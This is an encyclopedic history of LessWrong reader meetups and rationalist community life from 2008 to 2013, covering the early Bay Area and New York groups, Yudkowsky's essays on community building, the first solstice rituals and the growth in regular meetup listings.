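# LessWrong Meetups and Rationalist Group Houses, 2010 to 2013

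## Why did readers of a blog start meeting in person?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, founded LessWrong, a website about human reasoning, in 2009. Between 2010 and 2013 its readers formed regular local groups, first in New York and then in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere, and some began to share houses. Much of the community ended up in Berkeley, California. A common claim is that this concentration shaped the organizations that now work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Participants wrote most of the early record, in announcements, comment threads and essays, so it covers what organizers hoped for more fully than who came.

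### The blogs and the institute

The first gatherings were for readers of an older site, Overcoming Bias. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog in November 2006, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*, a chronology first compiled by Issa Rice. Yudkowsky was an early contributor and became, with Hanson, one of its two main writers. The blog was about bias in the psychologist's sense, meaning errors of judgment that people make consistently and in the same direction. Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen recommended it for its daily tips on beating such errors in *Expert Sitings* (2007), a column for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The welcome page gave the blog's aim as a question, how to obtain beliefs closer to reality. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel quoted it in *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008) and wondered whether removing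 bias was the right way to achieve that.

Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning from 2006 to 2009 became known as the Sequences, and an edited version was later published as a book, *Rationality*. In February 2009 he used his posts from Overcoming Bias as the first content for LessWrong, which old sources also write as "Less Wrong" or "LW". Readers could register, comment, vote on each other's comments and, from March, publish their own posts. People in the community around the site call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated here to the older philosophical school. EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists their interests as cognitive bias, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future) and Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as degrees of confidence that should change with evidence according to the rules of probability.

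The interest in existential risk came largely from Yudkowsky's other work. In 2000 he had helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length report for the institute, described how one might design a benevolent mind at or above the human level. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) connected this work with the psychology of error. In 2009 he explained the link himself in *The Craft and the Community*, a series of posts on LessWrong. He wrote that people need a little more rationality than usual to see the point of some causes, including his own, and that after years of getting bogged down he had turned to "creating rationalists" instead.

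A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) heard Yudkowsky speak on biases and giant risks at the institute's conference in New York and found the connection unpersuasive. Yudkowsky cited the tendency to find a story more plausible as it gains detail, an example he often used. The reporter called it ridiculous, arguing that plausible does not mean probable.

### The first meetings, 2008

Yudkowsky said he wanted to meet readers because he had nobody to talk to. In *Bay Area Bayesians Unite*, he pointed out that Hanson had fellow economists around him, while he himself belonged to no university and lived, he joked, in the echoing emptiness of Silicon Valley. Overcoming Bias had more than 2,000 visitors a day, so some of them had to be local. He put up a poll and promised to look for a place if at least 30 people answered.

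The result was a dinner on February 21, 2008, at a Sichuan restaurant in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. In reply to the invitation, fifteen people said they would "definitely" attend and another 27 said "maybe", but no count of the actual diners survives alongside these replies. Hanson was due to come too. Yudkowsky had eaten there to check the food, and he warned that the party might not fit in the private room.

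Regular meetings began that autumn, organized by Robin Gane-McCalla, a reader of the blog rather than one of its two main writers. The first was called for the evening of November 17 at TechShop, a members' workshop in Menlo Park. Yudkowsky noted that the venue was a room with seats rather than a restaurant, so people might get to talk to each other, and said he would try to stay in the background. A reader living abroad asked someone to bring a video camera. Yudkowsky (2008) announced the second meeting in *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm*. Gane-McCalla was to present some ideas on how to define intelligence, and anyone could bring a paper to pass around, an abstract to read aloud or a video to show. Yudkowsky also asked people to join a mailing group, because he did not want to advertise every meeting on the main blog.

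On November 18, the day after the first Menlo Park meeting, readers met in a seminar room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The hosts were Michael Vassar, who would serve as president of the Singularity Institute until early 2012, and two graduate students, Owain Evans of MIT and Dario Amodei of Princeton. Evans went on to lead Truthful AI, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, and Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic and became its chief executive. The announcement shows that Evans and Amodei were already in this circle in 2008, but not whether the evening affected their later careers.

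### The EconLog objection

That same month Hanson gave his readers a reason to distrust such evenings. In *The Evil Pleasure* (2008) he described as evil the deep pleasure people take in sharing a belief with their friends that most people don't hold, and the deeper pleasure of letting everyone know. He accepted that evidence may force a person to disagree with the majority, and that friends may have seen the same evidence, but he thought nobody should enjoy the disagreement.

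Hanson was holding meetups for Overcoming Bias readers in cities around the world. Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, wrote on EconLog, a blog published by Econlib (2008), that he was willing to bet one of the main things people did there was enjoy their shared quest against bias and look down on everyone outside it. Caplan concluded that Hanson was, by his own account, fostering evil.

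Caplan rejected the conclusion in his post *In Defense of Rationalist Clubs*, arguing that social pressure can work against bias as well as for it. At the lunch table he shared with Hanson, anyone who made a claim had to bet on it or change their mind, and the group thought less of those who did neither. He agreed that some clubs of self-declared rationalists betray their principles. In 1989 he had watched the last stages of the Ayn Rand Institute's purge of the philosopher David Kelley, and found it frightening. But he thought that giving up on clubs because one might betray its principles was a drastic overreaction.

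Hanson did not reply in the thread, but two readers more or less answered for him. They thought he had condemned the satisfaction of being right where others are wrong, not the enjoyment of being around people who agree with you. A third reader, Jason Malloy, thought Hanson's standard itself was unreasonable, because he saw pleasure in shared belief as basic to trust between people.

The first two readers drew a sound distinction, but it is hard to maintain in practice because a club for overcoming bias selects members for their opinion of everyone else. Caplan's defense is better, but it applies only to groups with a rule that penalizes careless beliefs. His lunch table had such a rule, while a dinner for strangers in Millbrae had no obvious equivalent.

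### "The Craft and the Community"

Yudkowsky published about thirty posts in March and April 2009, in the first weeks of LessWrong, on how to build communities that could improve the practice of reasoning. He worried less than Hanson about the pleasures of agreement, and thought people like his readers agreed with each other far too little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* by comparing two appeals for money. At his childhood synagogue, members called out their pledges from their seats, and each pledge encouraged the next. He ran the second appeal himself, over the internet, in the early years of the Singularity Institute. Donations arrived, including one for $111.11 with a warm note, but the only people who wrote to the mailing lists were those who had decided not to give. They questioned the institute's philosophy or suggested other possible donors. A donor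 who read the lists the next day would have believed that nobody else had donated.

Yudkowsky blamed two habits of his audience, which he described as atheists, libertarians, programmers, science fiction fans and the like. They show intelligence by objecting, so agreeing aloud feels servile, and they are embarrassed by strong feeling. In cults, by contrast, doubters keep quiet or leave, and those who remain grow more certain. He did not want to copy that, but he argued that a group that tolerates only disagreement also suppresses part of what its members think, so training should include practice in agreeing. Other posts in the series argued that people used to small bands demand too much influence before they will join a larger group, as if fifty partners each wanted a fifth of the money. They also shun those who are merely polite to cranks, which leaves few people they can work with.

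This evidence is weak because it comes from one appeal, which the man who ran it described years later without giving totals. He gave no figures for the synagogue either. It does show that the opinions visible on a mailing list can be very unrepresentative. We can only guess whether the donors' silence cost the institute money. A reader also suggested a simpler cause than embarrassment: people who agree can rely on the argument already made, so only those who disagree have to supply one.

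#### What to take from churches

Churches get large numbers of people to give time and money without paying them. In *Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?* Yudkowsky conceded that anyone who wanted help for flood victims would do better to ask the Pope than the atheist writer Richard Dawkins. He suspected that most of this effect came from being physically present at church and having religious neighbors, rather than from fear of hell. Rationalists were few and scattered. He bet that if all the readers of LessWrong lived within five miles of each other, they would get a lot more done, because of "sheer motivation" rather than easier coordination. He doubted that video calls could substitute, and thought the largest single step rationalists could take was to hold regular meetings of people contributing to the same task.

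This is the closest the early record comes to an argument for what the community later did, and members were still linking to it in 2020 when they debated where to live. Yudkowsky offered it as a suspicion, with no data, and his readers disagreed about it. One replied that churches and cults are strong because people commit themselves to a hierarchy, whereas LessWrong's readers had made no such commitment and would leave as soon as staying became inconvenient. The same reader thought even a five-dollar membership card might help. Another advised people to come together over something worth doing and let the bonds form around it, since groups that aim at togetherness tend to become absorbed in themselves. A third asked whether there were any non-religious monasteries, where people would study, work and live together.

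*Church vs. Taskforce*, of March 28, 2009, was more practical. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not understand church life well, and that "brownies and babysitting" were the first benefits that came to mind. He would have dropped the early Sunday mornings, the formal clothes, the same preacher on the same theme every week, and the costly building that stands idle when several groups could share it. He wanted to keep the help in a crisis and the welcome for newcomers, especially those new to a city who knew nobody. He said all of it should be tested. To give the groups a purpose, he proposed local "taskforces" that would each take on some of the work the world needs. In a city with too few people for a specialized group, a mixed group of fifteen rationalists would be enough.

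In the comments on the essay, one reader wanted book clubs, "if we ever do organise LessWrong meetups". Another, who helped run community events built around nightclubs and art spaces, warned that such projects depend on acceptance, and that none of theirs would have worked if they had admitted only clever people. The essay had some effect on later groups, since a 2011 account of the New York group links to it.

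#### Why the teaching needed tests

Yudkowsky also saw how a school of rationality could go wrong. Martial arts schools whose masters no longer fight outsiders can spend generations teaching moves that fail in a real fight, and students who have invested years in them have a strong motive not to notice. In his telling, schools of psychotherapy multiplied because therapists gained prestige by founding new ones and nobody could show that any worked better than the others.

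*Three Levels of Rationality Verification* sorts the possible remedies by what they are good for:

- A reputational test puts the teacher up against reality, as when a martial arts master fights the masters of other schools. It keeps a field honest without revealing which part of the teaching works.
- An experimental test compares, say, a hundred students taught by one method with a hundred taught by another, assigned at random. The measure can be crude. Asking people how happy they are on a scale of one to ten is good enough for averages.
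- An organizational test has to judge individuals accurately even when they have a strong incentive to cheat, as an entrance examination does.

He had no such test for rationality at any level, and ended by begging his readers to think of one. In *Rationality Verification*, a LessWrong wiki entry last updated in 2021, Yudkowsky and Ravid still call the lack of one possibly the largest problem for anyone who wants to train people to reason better. It also matters to Caplan's defense of clubs, because a bet is a small reputational test, and a group without anything similar can mistake enjoying each other's company for making progress. Yudkowsky finished the series uneasily, thinking it had pushed the site toward discussion about discussion and had made people's actual achievements look small beside grander dreams.

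### Meetings in 2009

Readers started meeting without waiting for taskforces to form. On April 4, a week after *Church vs. Taskforce*, six people met in a café above a London bookshop for a little over three hours. In *The First London Rationalist Meetup*, Tomasz (2009) reported that they played a game of estimating how much maize Mexico produces, with one player secretly trying to mislead the others. Tomasz concluded that the players were confused enough without the saboteur. New York readers also held their first meeting that month.

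The Bay Area gathering of July 12 was larger and took place in a Santa Clara house where most of the Singularity Institute's summer interns were living. The announcement, *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*, listed Hanson, Vassar and the interns as guests. When a newcomer asked what to expect, a regular answered that four to six of the institute's full-time staff would be there and praised their intellects at length. To reassure the newcomer, he added that a few guests, himself included, were only two standard deviations above average in IQ. The newcomer found this "fairly terrifying". Others quickly replied that plenty of shy people would be there.

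The guests who posted afterwards had enjoyed the gathering. Some guests had presented designs for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can), and others had theories about important diseases. One guest had to wander through the house introducing himself, so he asked for name tags, a host to greet people and an icebreaker game. Satisfied guests are the most likely to post, so the thread is little help in learning about people who came once and didn't return.

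In October readers in the Boston area arranged to meet at a Starbucks in Cambridge. *Boston Area Less Wrong Meetup* (2009) named four people connected with LessWrong and the institute who had confirmed they would come, including Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. The institute's people regularly attended these early events as founders, hosts or guests, so readers curious about its work could meet the staff in person.

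## How did the New York group become a community?

The New York group started when Robin Hanson visited the city in April 2009 for a conference on prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events. He arranged an evening with his readers on the 24th, and about fifteen people came over the course of the night. One of them, Will Ryan, handed out his business card and offered to start a mailing list, and the readers took the name Overcoming Bias NYC.

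Ryan became the group's organizer a year later. In 2011, under the name Cosmos, he published a long account of it on LessWrong, and most of what anyone knows about the first two years comes from him. The history in LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) follows his wording almost sentence for sentence, with his name in place of "I", so it isn't independent evidence. Ryan was also trying to recruit readers elsewhere to found groups or move to New York, and he told them he had not believed life could be this much fun. His dates and the order of events are probably right, because other members read the post and could have corrected it, but his explanations are harder to check.

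### From a diner to a living room

The first meetings had no fixed time or place. Ryan later warned organizers that asking everyone for their preferences rarely works and can drag on without a decision. In August 2009 Jasen Murray, the member keenest to keep the group going, avoided this problem by promising to be at a set place at a set time, twice a month, for at least two hours, whoever else came. Enough people liked him to come, and the meetup became regular. Murray also tried to move the group's planning to the website Meetup, but members would not use two services, so planning stayed on the mailing list and the Meetup page became the group's public page.

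In April 2010 Murray left to work for the Singularity Institute in California, and Ryan took over. Members agreed on several changes at once. They would meet every week, with games every other week, and discuss specific problems instead of general theory. They moved most meetings from a diner to a private home, where they could avoid loud crowds and didn't have to order food. For a time they also banned talk of artificial general intelligence and of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI with benevolent goals.

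Ryan did not explain the ban, but he listed it next to the move away from theory and wrote that together the changes turned the meetup into a social group concerned with practical benefits, so AI had probably been taking up evenings that members wanted for other things. New York's readers grew close partly by not discussing AI, which complicates the idea that meetups led people to AI safety. The ban had ended by March 2018, when, according to LessWrong Wiki, the weekly topics included functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice developed at MIRI, and "safely interruptible agents", AI systems that do not learn to stop people from switching them off.

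In June 2010 the group began holding strategy sessions, in which it helped any member who asked to rethink some part of their life. Ryan saw them as a resource for people who felt indecisive or suspected that their reasoning had gone wrong. He also began hugging people in greeting, and others did the same. He wrote that many members found socializing hard and could practice on each other without fear of judgment before trying it elsewhere. He thought the hugs had a deep psychological effect, and he reported that members were clearly becoming more sociable outside the group too. Over the summer the group played fewer games and spent more time teaching each other skills. By the fall members were using the list to invite one another to parties, concerts and camping trips.

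That October Ryan told everyone on the list to reply or be removed. He wanted to know how many members he really had and to motivate the most committed. By his account, the group then developed faster. More women joined the group, which had been almost entirely male. Visitors came from the West Coast with new ideas, and one stayed for an extended period. Members set themselves weekly goals and had to stand up and admit when they missed them. Ryan also reported that members said they were much happier.

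The cull may have had less effect than its place in the story suggests. It happened in the same months as the visits and the goal-setting, and Ryan did not try to separate their effects. Removing people who don't answer e-mail also raises the group's average enthusiasm, even if nobody becomes more enthusiastic.

By early 2011 the group no longer fit in its usual meeting place, and Ryan believed that friendship, its main strength, would fail above a certain size. The members decided to split into three groups that would each meet weekly, all open to everyone in the group. Andrew Rettek would teach cognitive biases at Columbia University, Ryan's group would work on self-improvement, and Zvi Mowshowitz's would keep up the discussions and game nights. Rettek had already started lecturing. In *Truth, Bayes and Rationality*, Ryan, signing as Will, invited the public to hear him present the first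 part of the Sequences on Saturday, February 5, in a classroom downtown, with food and more talk afterwards. That notice is one of the few traces of the group from before Ryan wrote his account.

The three-way split may not have lasted. In July 2012, a member named Tom McCabe described the group's calendar and mentioned one regular weekly meeting, on Tuesdays, with Mowshowitz as the contact. He proposed adding another on Saturdays for people who worked during the week.

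### Growth through friends

Ryan wrote that almost all of the New York group's growth had come from members bringing friends, and that rationality as such was not the main attraction. People liked the company and invited others. If so, the karaoke and nights of dancing he described were also how the group recruited.

In the comments, a woman in the group gave some support to Ryan's claim. She had joined because a friend who read LessWrong invited her. Of the other women, a couple had been there from the beginning and one was a friend of an early member, but she didn't know how the rest had joined. She advised a Bay Area reader who despaired of attracting women to have members invite women they already knew. Her own connection to the group still began with the website, since her friend had found the group through the site or alongside it, but Ryan's claim is about how the group spread after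 that.

When a group grows through friends, people who enjoy the company stay and the rest leave quietly, a drawback he did not discuss. A commenter who knew the group well said that some people stopped coming after one or a few visits, rarely giving a reason, and that there was no good data on them. Ryan promised new members that they would be "drastically more happy". Without knowing who left, nobody can tell how much the group made people happy and how much it just kept the people it suited.

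Ryan also urged organizers to work hard to find interested women, and to take care when discussing gender in front of newcomers. With this advice he had linked to an article with "PUA" in its title, short for pickup artist, a man who studies techniques of seduction. Several readers objected that the link insulted the women he hoped to attract. Ryan answered that the article had nothing to do with seduction, but he removed the link and said he would not repeat the mistake. In another thread that spring, a reader described men at LessWrong meetups "swarming" around each woman present. Another admitted to doing this routinely. Others, including one from London, said they had not seen it.

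Ryan thought the group's greatest strength was that it gave each member many people whose reasoning they could trust. If one person found a good way to exercise or a useful form of therapy, the rest could adopt it. He wrote that a member who disagreed with everyone else should take the disagreement seriously as evidence. But agreement among friends who have read the same essays and spend their weekends together is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, because their opinions are less independent. Ryan also noticed that large discussions seldom changed anyone's mind and that most useful insights came from conversations between two or three people.

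### "Cult alert"

Ryan mentioned in passing that in the fall of 2010 several members had ended old relationships, and some had begun new ones within the group. One reader quoted the sentence and replied, "Cult alert." Another asked whether people should worry if their partner was thinking of going to a meetup.

Yudkowsky answered that the New York group had shown that rationality makes people more attractive partners. He imagined three responses to a hurtful remark. The first partner accuses the speaker of wanting to cause pain. The second says that the remark hurts, whatever the speaker meant. The third apologizes for reacting badly and admits to still feeling hurt despite knowing that the speaker almost certainly meant no harm. He then imagined someone who lives with the first partner joining a group full of single people like the third. The group's members also understand the sunk cost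 fallacy, the mistake of persisting with something because of what one has already put into it. Yudkowsky left readers to work out what happens next. He added that he was sick of hearing people yell "Cult!" whenever rationalists tried to coordinate as well as a model railroad club.

Another reader replied that like-minded people in a close community will pair off even if all they have in common is halitosis, which does not make halitosis attractive. The same reader thought that anyone who could no longer stand being around non-rationalists had handicapped themselves and made the accusation more plausible. Someone else pointed out that people who ignore sunk costs would leave unhappy relationships sooner, so a few breakups among new members were to be expected even without pressure from the group. One commenter defended the original two words as a warning about public relations rather than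 an accusation.

The halitosis reply is better than Yudkowsky's argument, because being brought together explains the new couples well enough. The breakups are harder to judge because Ryan did not say how many there were or whether other members had encouraged them, and he did not give the former partners' side.

### Yudkowsky's letter to the group

Yudkowsky called the New York members the first LessWrong readers to form a real community in *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians* (Yudkowsky, 2011), an essay he sent them after his first visit and later posted at McCabe's request. He congratulated them on having made rationality fun, which he had not realized was so important until he saw it. He joked that most groups excited about strange new ways of living would have been reading each other's auras by then. But he worried that the members might enjoy themselves so much that they forgot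 what the group was for.

Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute was the first to worry that members might start to wonder what rationality gave them that a paleo diet did not. Yudkowsky was less concerned once he had met them, but he saw how the problem could arise. A group that helps its members live better attracts people who want that help but have no special interest in reasoning, and some of them will doubt that the reasoning contributes anything. He predicted that if the group grew large and lost sight of its higher purposes, the first serious difficulty would split it. Ryan credited almost all of the group's growth to recruitment through friends, which was likely to bring in people without a special interest in reasoning.

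Yudkowsky accepted part of the blame. He had focused the Sequences on very hard scientific problems and written too little about daily life, though he thought the ideas applied there too. For example, people remember half a brownie about as fondly as a whole one if they can't see the other half. He also admitted that he had neglected hard work and courage. On his way out of New York, he had wanted to give away two subway cards with a little money left on them but was reluctant to approach strangers. He treated it as practice and asked three times before he found a taker.

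His main practical advice was to measure how well the group's teaching methods worked, even with very few people, and to do the same for members' experiments on themselves. Otherwise, he warned, much as he had in 2009, the group would end up like psychoanalysis. He was wary of self-improvement as an end in itself. On the West Coast he would hear that somebody was making amazing strides, and hear it again a month later, but never hear about anything the person had done. He advised members to praise each other for specific actions.

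In the harshest passage of the letter, he argued that trying to rescue people who can't be helped makes a group less fun, which keeps newcomers away. The group should therefore set a time limit, "like four months", for working on anyone who seemed fixable. If the person still took more than they gave after that and was less fun than the average member, the group should "fire them". A committee of perhaps three should decide, so that no single person could give in to pity. Anyone who scared off newcomers, including men who were creepy toward women, should get an ultimatum immediately or be removed at once.

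He had a fair point about creeps, and a small group without rules often finds it hard to act on such complaints. But the four-month rule compares people with the average member, and that average rises each time the group removes someone below it. The rule would also be hardest on lonely and awkward people, the same people Ryan said the group had helped. In practice the New Yorkers seem to have been gentler. A commenter on Ryan's post knew of only one person they had turned away, who drank too much and disrupted meetings for several weeks. Members discussed it for hours and offered to let the person return sober, but the person chose not to come back.

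### The first solstice

In December 2011 about twenty members gathered for the group's first winter solstice celebration, with dinner and an evening of songs and readings. Raymond Arnold, who wrote as Raemon and had been coming to meetups for about a year, created the event. In *Designing Ritual* (Arnold), written afterwards as a guide for other groups, he explained that he had first planned a caroling party based on the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, an American horror writer of the 1920s in whose fictional universe human life is insignificant. He got the idea of celebrating the solstice later, when he read about Stonehenge and how people hauled its stones over great distances and lined them up with the midwinter sun.

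Arnold took the ritual's structure from his family's Christmas Eve, where twenty or more relatives sing for hours and the carols move from silly to solemn. Most of the content came from the Sequences, which he credited with bringing the group together. The group had already held a "Rationalist Seder" that spring, modeled on the Jewish Passover meal, and it had small habits such as passing dark chocolate around the room. Arnold found the chocolate habit comforting, though he did not much like dark chocolate. He advised other groups to look for customs of their own, because a ritual feels right only when it is already partly familiar.

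The evening began in a room full of candles, lamps and lava lights, with comic songs about monsters. The guests put out the lights one after another, and the songs grew darker. Between songs, they read from Lovecraft and from shortened versions of Yudkowsky's essays. They also recited the Litany of Tarski, which expresses a wish to believe something if it is true and disbelieve it if it is false. They repeated it several times, each time about a grimmer possibility. A single candle remained for the last reading, an essay by Yudkowsky on how human love arose from evolution. After a moment in the dark, the songs turned hopeful.

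Arnold's review was mixed. Everyone he spoke to wanted to do it again, and most had found at least one moment moving, though seldom the same one. A few said he had brought them close to tears in the dark part and then not given them enough cheerful songs to recover. There was too much Lovecraft. The lights had kept causing trouble, since people forgot to turn them off, and when only a few were left on, nobody could read the words. Arnold had felt like a performer, or a scientist watching an experiment, and had felt the deep emotion he hoped for only while he was preparing.

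He knew that friends who had just enjoyed his party would be reluctant to criticize it, so he set up an anonymous feedback box. He received two comments. One was from a member who had stayed away and feared that the group would look like a cult. The other was about a song on the Singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human AI will transform the world. Asking for anonymous feedback is a better method than counting compliments, but two comments are very little evidence.

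Most readers on LessWrong were enthusiastic, more so than one of the few doubters had expected. That reader asked what would happen if the community sang a catchy song about one of its core beliefs for ten years, then learned the belief was false. Some people would surely want to keep the song for tradition's sake. Arnold replied that the first rule in his booklet required the group to review every ritual each year and change at least one it had never changed before. Another reader thought this defeated the purpose, because rituals work by repetition. The rule protects the group only if people are willing to drop the parts they love, and no one could know after a single year whether they would be.

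Arnold had written that early peoples feared starving at midwinter, but several readers pointed out that food stores run out near the end of winter, around March. He reworded the passage, then remarked that nobody had challenged his description of ancient people as terrified that the gods were leaving them, which he had more or less made up.

### Megameetups and a reporter

Arnold had kept the first solstice private, partly because the room had few seats and partly because the members weren't sure they wanted to share it. His account of it drew people from elsewhere. A reader in Ohio, more than three hours from any meetup, offered to organize a carpool for the next solstice.

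Groups from several cities were already starting to gather in New York for weekend events they called megameetups. In *Meetup East Coast Super Fun Rationalists Sleepover Party*, the planners of one such event expected more guests than the local members had couches for. Somebody suggested giving everyone modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. A reader near Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had never been to a local meetup thought the sleepover would be an ideal first one. *Meetup : LessWrong Megameetup* (aarondtucker, 2012) announced the second East Coast megameetup for February 4, at a house belonging to Leverage Research. The organizers planned to set up a webcam so that distant readers could hear the talks.

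The summer festival of June 23, 2012 was more ambitious. *Mega Meetup Summer Festival hosted by New York* (2012) invited LessWrong readers from around the world. Some people could not come because the date fell during a rationality training camp, but the organizers kept it because they thought any date would exclude somebody. *Meetup : Summer Festival Megameetup at NYC* listed a picnic in Central Park, contests of strength, singing and dancing, with a dinner party the night before.

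McCabe reported in *New York Less Wrong* (2012), a week after the festival, that everyone had enjoyed it and that the group had met many people who did not normally come to meetups. He wanted the group to grow much larger but expected problems. Nobody would know everyone in a group of five hundred, as people soon do in a room of five. People would also fight over who led a group of a thousand, while the leader of ten is mostly whoever has the most comfortable apartment. He thought LessWrong had too few readers to sustain a large group, so past a certain size New York would have to help the website grow or admit people with no interest in rationality.

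McCabe had many ideas, including membership dues, business cards and a private wiki with members' faces and interests, and he said that some were probably bad. One reader asked why anyone would want to build such a community. Another answered that belonging to one is pleasant in itself, and that people find it easier to keep good habits among others who share them. A third urged McCabe to write down goals and predictions in advance and keep careful notes, so that later groups could learn from the result. Yudkowsky had asked the New Yorkers to do much the same a year earlier.

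That July the group also received its first prominent press coverage. Nitasha Tiku's article "Faith, Hope, and Singularity" appeared on the cover of the *New York Observer*, and readers argued about it in *Article about LW Faith Hope and Singularity*. One said that Tiku had come to a private party, announced on a semi-public list, and talked to people without telling them she was a reporter. Another remarked on how interested she was in members' sex lives. The reader who started the discussion knew the groups in Toronto and Waterloo, in Canada, and did not recognize them in her description.

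Others thought Tiku had been kind. One admired how little of the article was false, given that it was light journalism about a strange subject. A former member of the New York group cheerfully agreed that they were silly people who liked to lie in cuddle piles and didn't much care about looking dignified. A reader familiar with London and Edinburgh said that New York and Berkeley differed in kind from groups almost anywhere else. Much of the quarrel was about tone and whether open talk of unusual relationships would put off donors to the Singularity Institute. Ryan and the replies to Tiku's article agree, at least, that the New Yorkers were physically close.

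### The second solstice

Arnold opened the next solstice celebration to everyone. According to *Meetup : Winter Solstice Megameetup* (2012), the singing would be on Saturday, December 15, in Winterfell, a house in Manhattan that he and four other members had recently acquired. Sunday would be free for conversation, because he knew some people enjoyed large gatherings but not rituals. Visitors could sleep on the floor.

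About fifty people squeezed into the living room. Some had flown in from California, and one had come from Maryland with a friend after reading about the first celebration. Arnold had worried that he would again feel like an observer. This time, he wrote, people wept and held each other during the darkest part of the evening, and he was among them. He thought the program was much too long. A guest with attention deficit disorder, who got through it by playing with light-up gloves, agreed.

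The objections on LessWrong were stronger than the year before. One reader felt "creeped out" by the idea and asked why the group couldn't just hold a party. This reader argued that reading Yudkowsky's essays by candlelight ties people too closely to views they should be ready to give up. Another warned that people who skipped a ritual meant to bind the community might conclude that they didn't care about the community, whereas skipping a board game night might only lead them to conclude that they didn't care for board games. Defenders pointed to the ritual-free Sunday, and noted that Yudkowsky and most of the site's top contributors had not attended, so nobody who stayed home needed to feel left out. This answers the concern about pressure on readers in general, but is less convincing for New York members, whose closest friends were in the room.

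The celebration soon spread. A group in Columbus, Ohio, held its own that winter with about ten close friends, and found reciting and singing more awkward in such a small group. *Solstice/Ritual/Megameetups, 2013* (2013) describes Arnold's plans for events in several cities and a public one in New York with at least 100 seats, or as many as 800 if he could find a hall. The public event would cater to skeptics and humanists, and there would be a smaller gathering for LessWrong readers. *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014) recounts how, a year later, he flew to the Bay Area for a solstice he had not organized and found about thirty people at the dress rehearsal. New Yorkers were still combining a solstice with a megameetup in December 2024, according to *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* (2024).

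The weekly meetings stayed small. According to LessWrong Wiki, they drew seven to fifteen people in November 2017, no more than had come to meet Hanson in 2009, while the solstice brought in hundreds from other cities each year. By then Arnold had moved to California.

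## What did the meetups in other cities do, and did they work?

Soon after Ryan published his account of New York, Lucas Sloan set out to copy the group in Berkeley. He had been holding LessWrong meetups there for about eight months when he wrote to Bay Area readers in March 2011. Seven people had come to the first meetup and about 40 to the latest, far more than he had hoped for. But for two months he had been hearing from people who had come back delighted from visiting New York, and he wanted what they had found there, a close group of like-minded friends. The conversation in Berkeley was good, but he felt no personal connection with most of the people who came, including some he had met many times.

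### Berkeley copies New York

Sloan thought his meetups were too big and too infrequent. Four hours with 40 people allows about six minutes each, too little for a proper conversation. The crowd split into about ten groups of four, and people moved between them as their interest shifted. At the first meetup, seven people had shared one conversation and got to know each other. Meeting only once a month made the problem worse, because guests could forget new acquaintances by the next meetup. It also encouraged people to discuss lofty subjects, when friendships usually grow out of small talk.

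Sloan tried to fix this by holding more meetups. He would host a dinner every Wednesday at a Starbucks in Berkeley, and Shannon Friedman and Divia Melwani would host one every Thursday at Tortuga, a shared house in Mountain View. With two dinners a week, people would feel less pressure to come to any particular one, and Sloan hoped each would be more intimate. He kept one Saturday meetup a month for newcomers and friends.

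One reader objected that a weekly meetup with no topic never gives people a reason to go this week rather than next, so they may stop going altogether. The reader suggested giving some of the evenings a simple theme. Other people mentioned practical obstacles. One had an organic chemistry lab on Wednesdays, and another, who was thinking about meetups in San Francisco, warned that a long walk from the train station would keep away even people who meant to come.

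The Mountain View group did slow down, and by December it was meeting every other week, according to *Weekly LW Meetups* (2011), one of the notices that LessWrong published each Friday. Both groups were still on the site's list of regular meetups two years later. Sloan had called the weekly dinners only a good first step, and he wrote before they began, so his post doesn't show whether they produced the friendships he wanted.

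New York's methods also reached organizers through a page of tips on LessWrong, which took most of its material from Ryan's post. The page repeated his advice on scheduling and told organizers to meet in whichever nearby area had the most readers. It ranked activities by how many people they attracted. Purely social evenings were usually poorly attended, because members found it harder to justify hanging out than going to something with a purpose. Discussions of a set topic did well, and so did talks if the subject interested enough people.

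These observations support the reader's suggestion that Sloan's dinners have themes. They also fit Ryan's claim that people came to New York for the company, if members needed a respectable reason to leave the house and then stayed for their friends. But most of the page came from one group, so its advice amounted to guesses for other groups to try.

### How many groups there were

The Friday notices listed the places with regular meetups. *Weekly LW Meetups* (2011) listed 15 at the start of November 2011. In January 2012 there were 16 in *Weekly LW Meetups*, where Adamek (2012) gave readers his e-mail address for additions. The number rose to 19 by April 27, 2012 (*Weekly LW Meetups*), fell to 16 by November 16 (*Weekly LW Meetups*, 2012), and was 20 on November 8, 2013 (*Weekly LW Meetups*).

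Growth was slow, but the groups were changing more than the totals show. Only seven places were on the regular list in every notice from November 2011, December 2011, January, April and November 2012, and February and November 2013. They were Austin, Berkeley, Cambridge in Massachusetts, Mountain View, New York, Toronto and West Los Angeles. In late 2011 four of the 15 regular groups were in the Bay Area, but by the following April San Francisco was off the list and Marin, north of the city, met only irregularly. Meanwhile, groups had started in Ohio, Portland, Salt Lake City and Waterloo, Ontario. Brussels and Vienna had joined the list by November 2013, when seven of the 20 places were outside the United States, up from four of 15 in late 2011.

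The label "regular" did not always match how often a group met. Seattle lost the label in December 2011 and had it back in January. London went without it for at least the winter of 2012 to 2013, although the group announced Sunday meetups in November and February. Madison, Wisconsin, was listed as irregular until about the time a reader pointed out that it met every Monday. The compilers depended on such corrections and asked readers to report any group that had stopped meeting. *Weekly LW Meetups* (2013), published on February 8, lists the same 16 places as regular as in the previous November, which could mean that the groups were stable or that nobody had reported a change.

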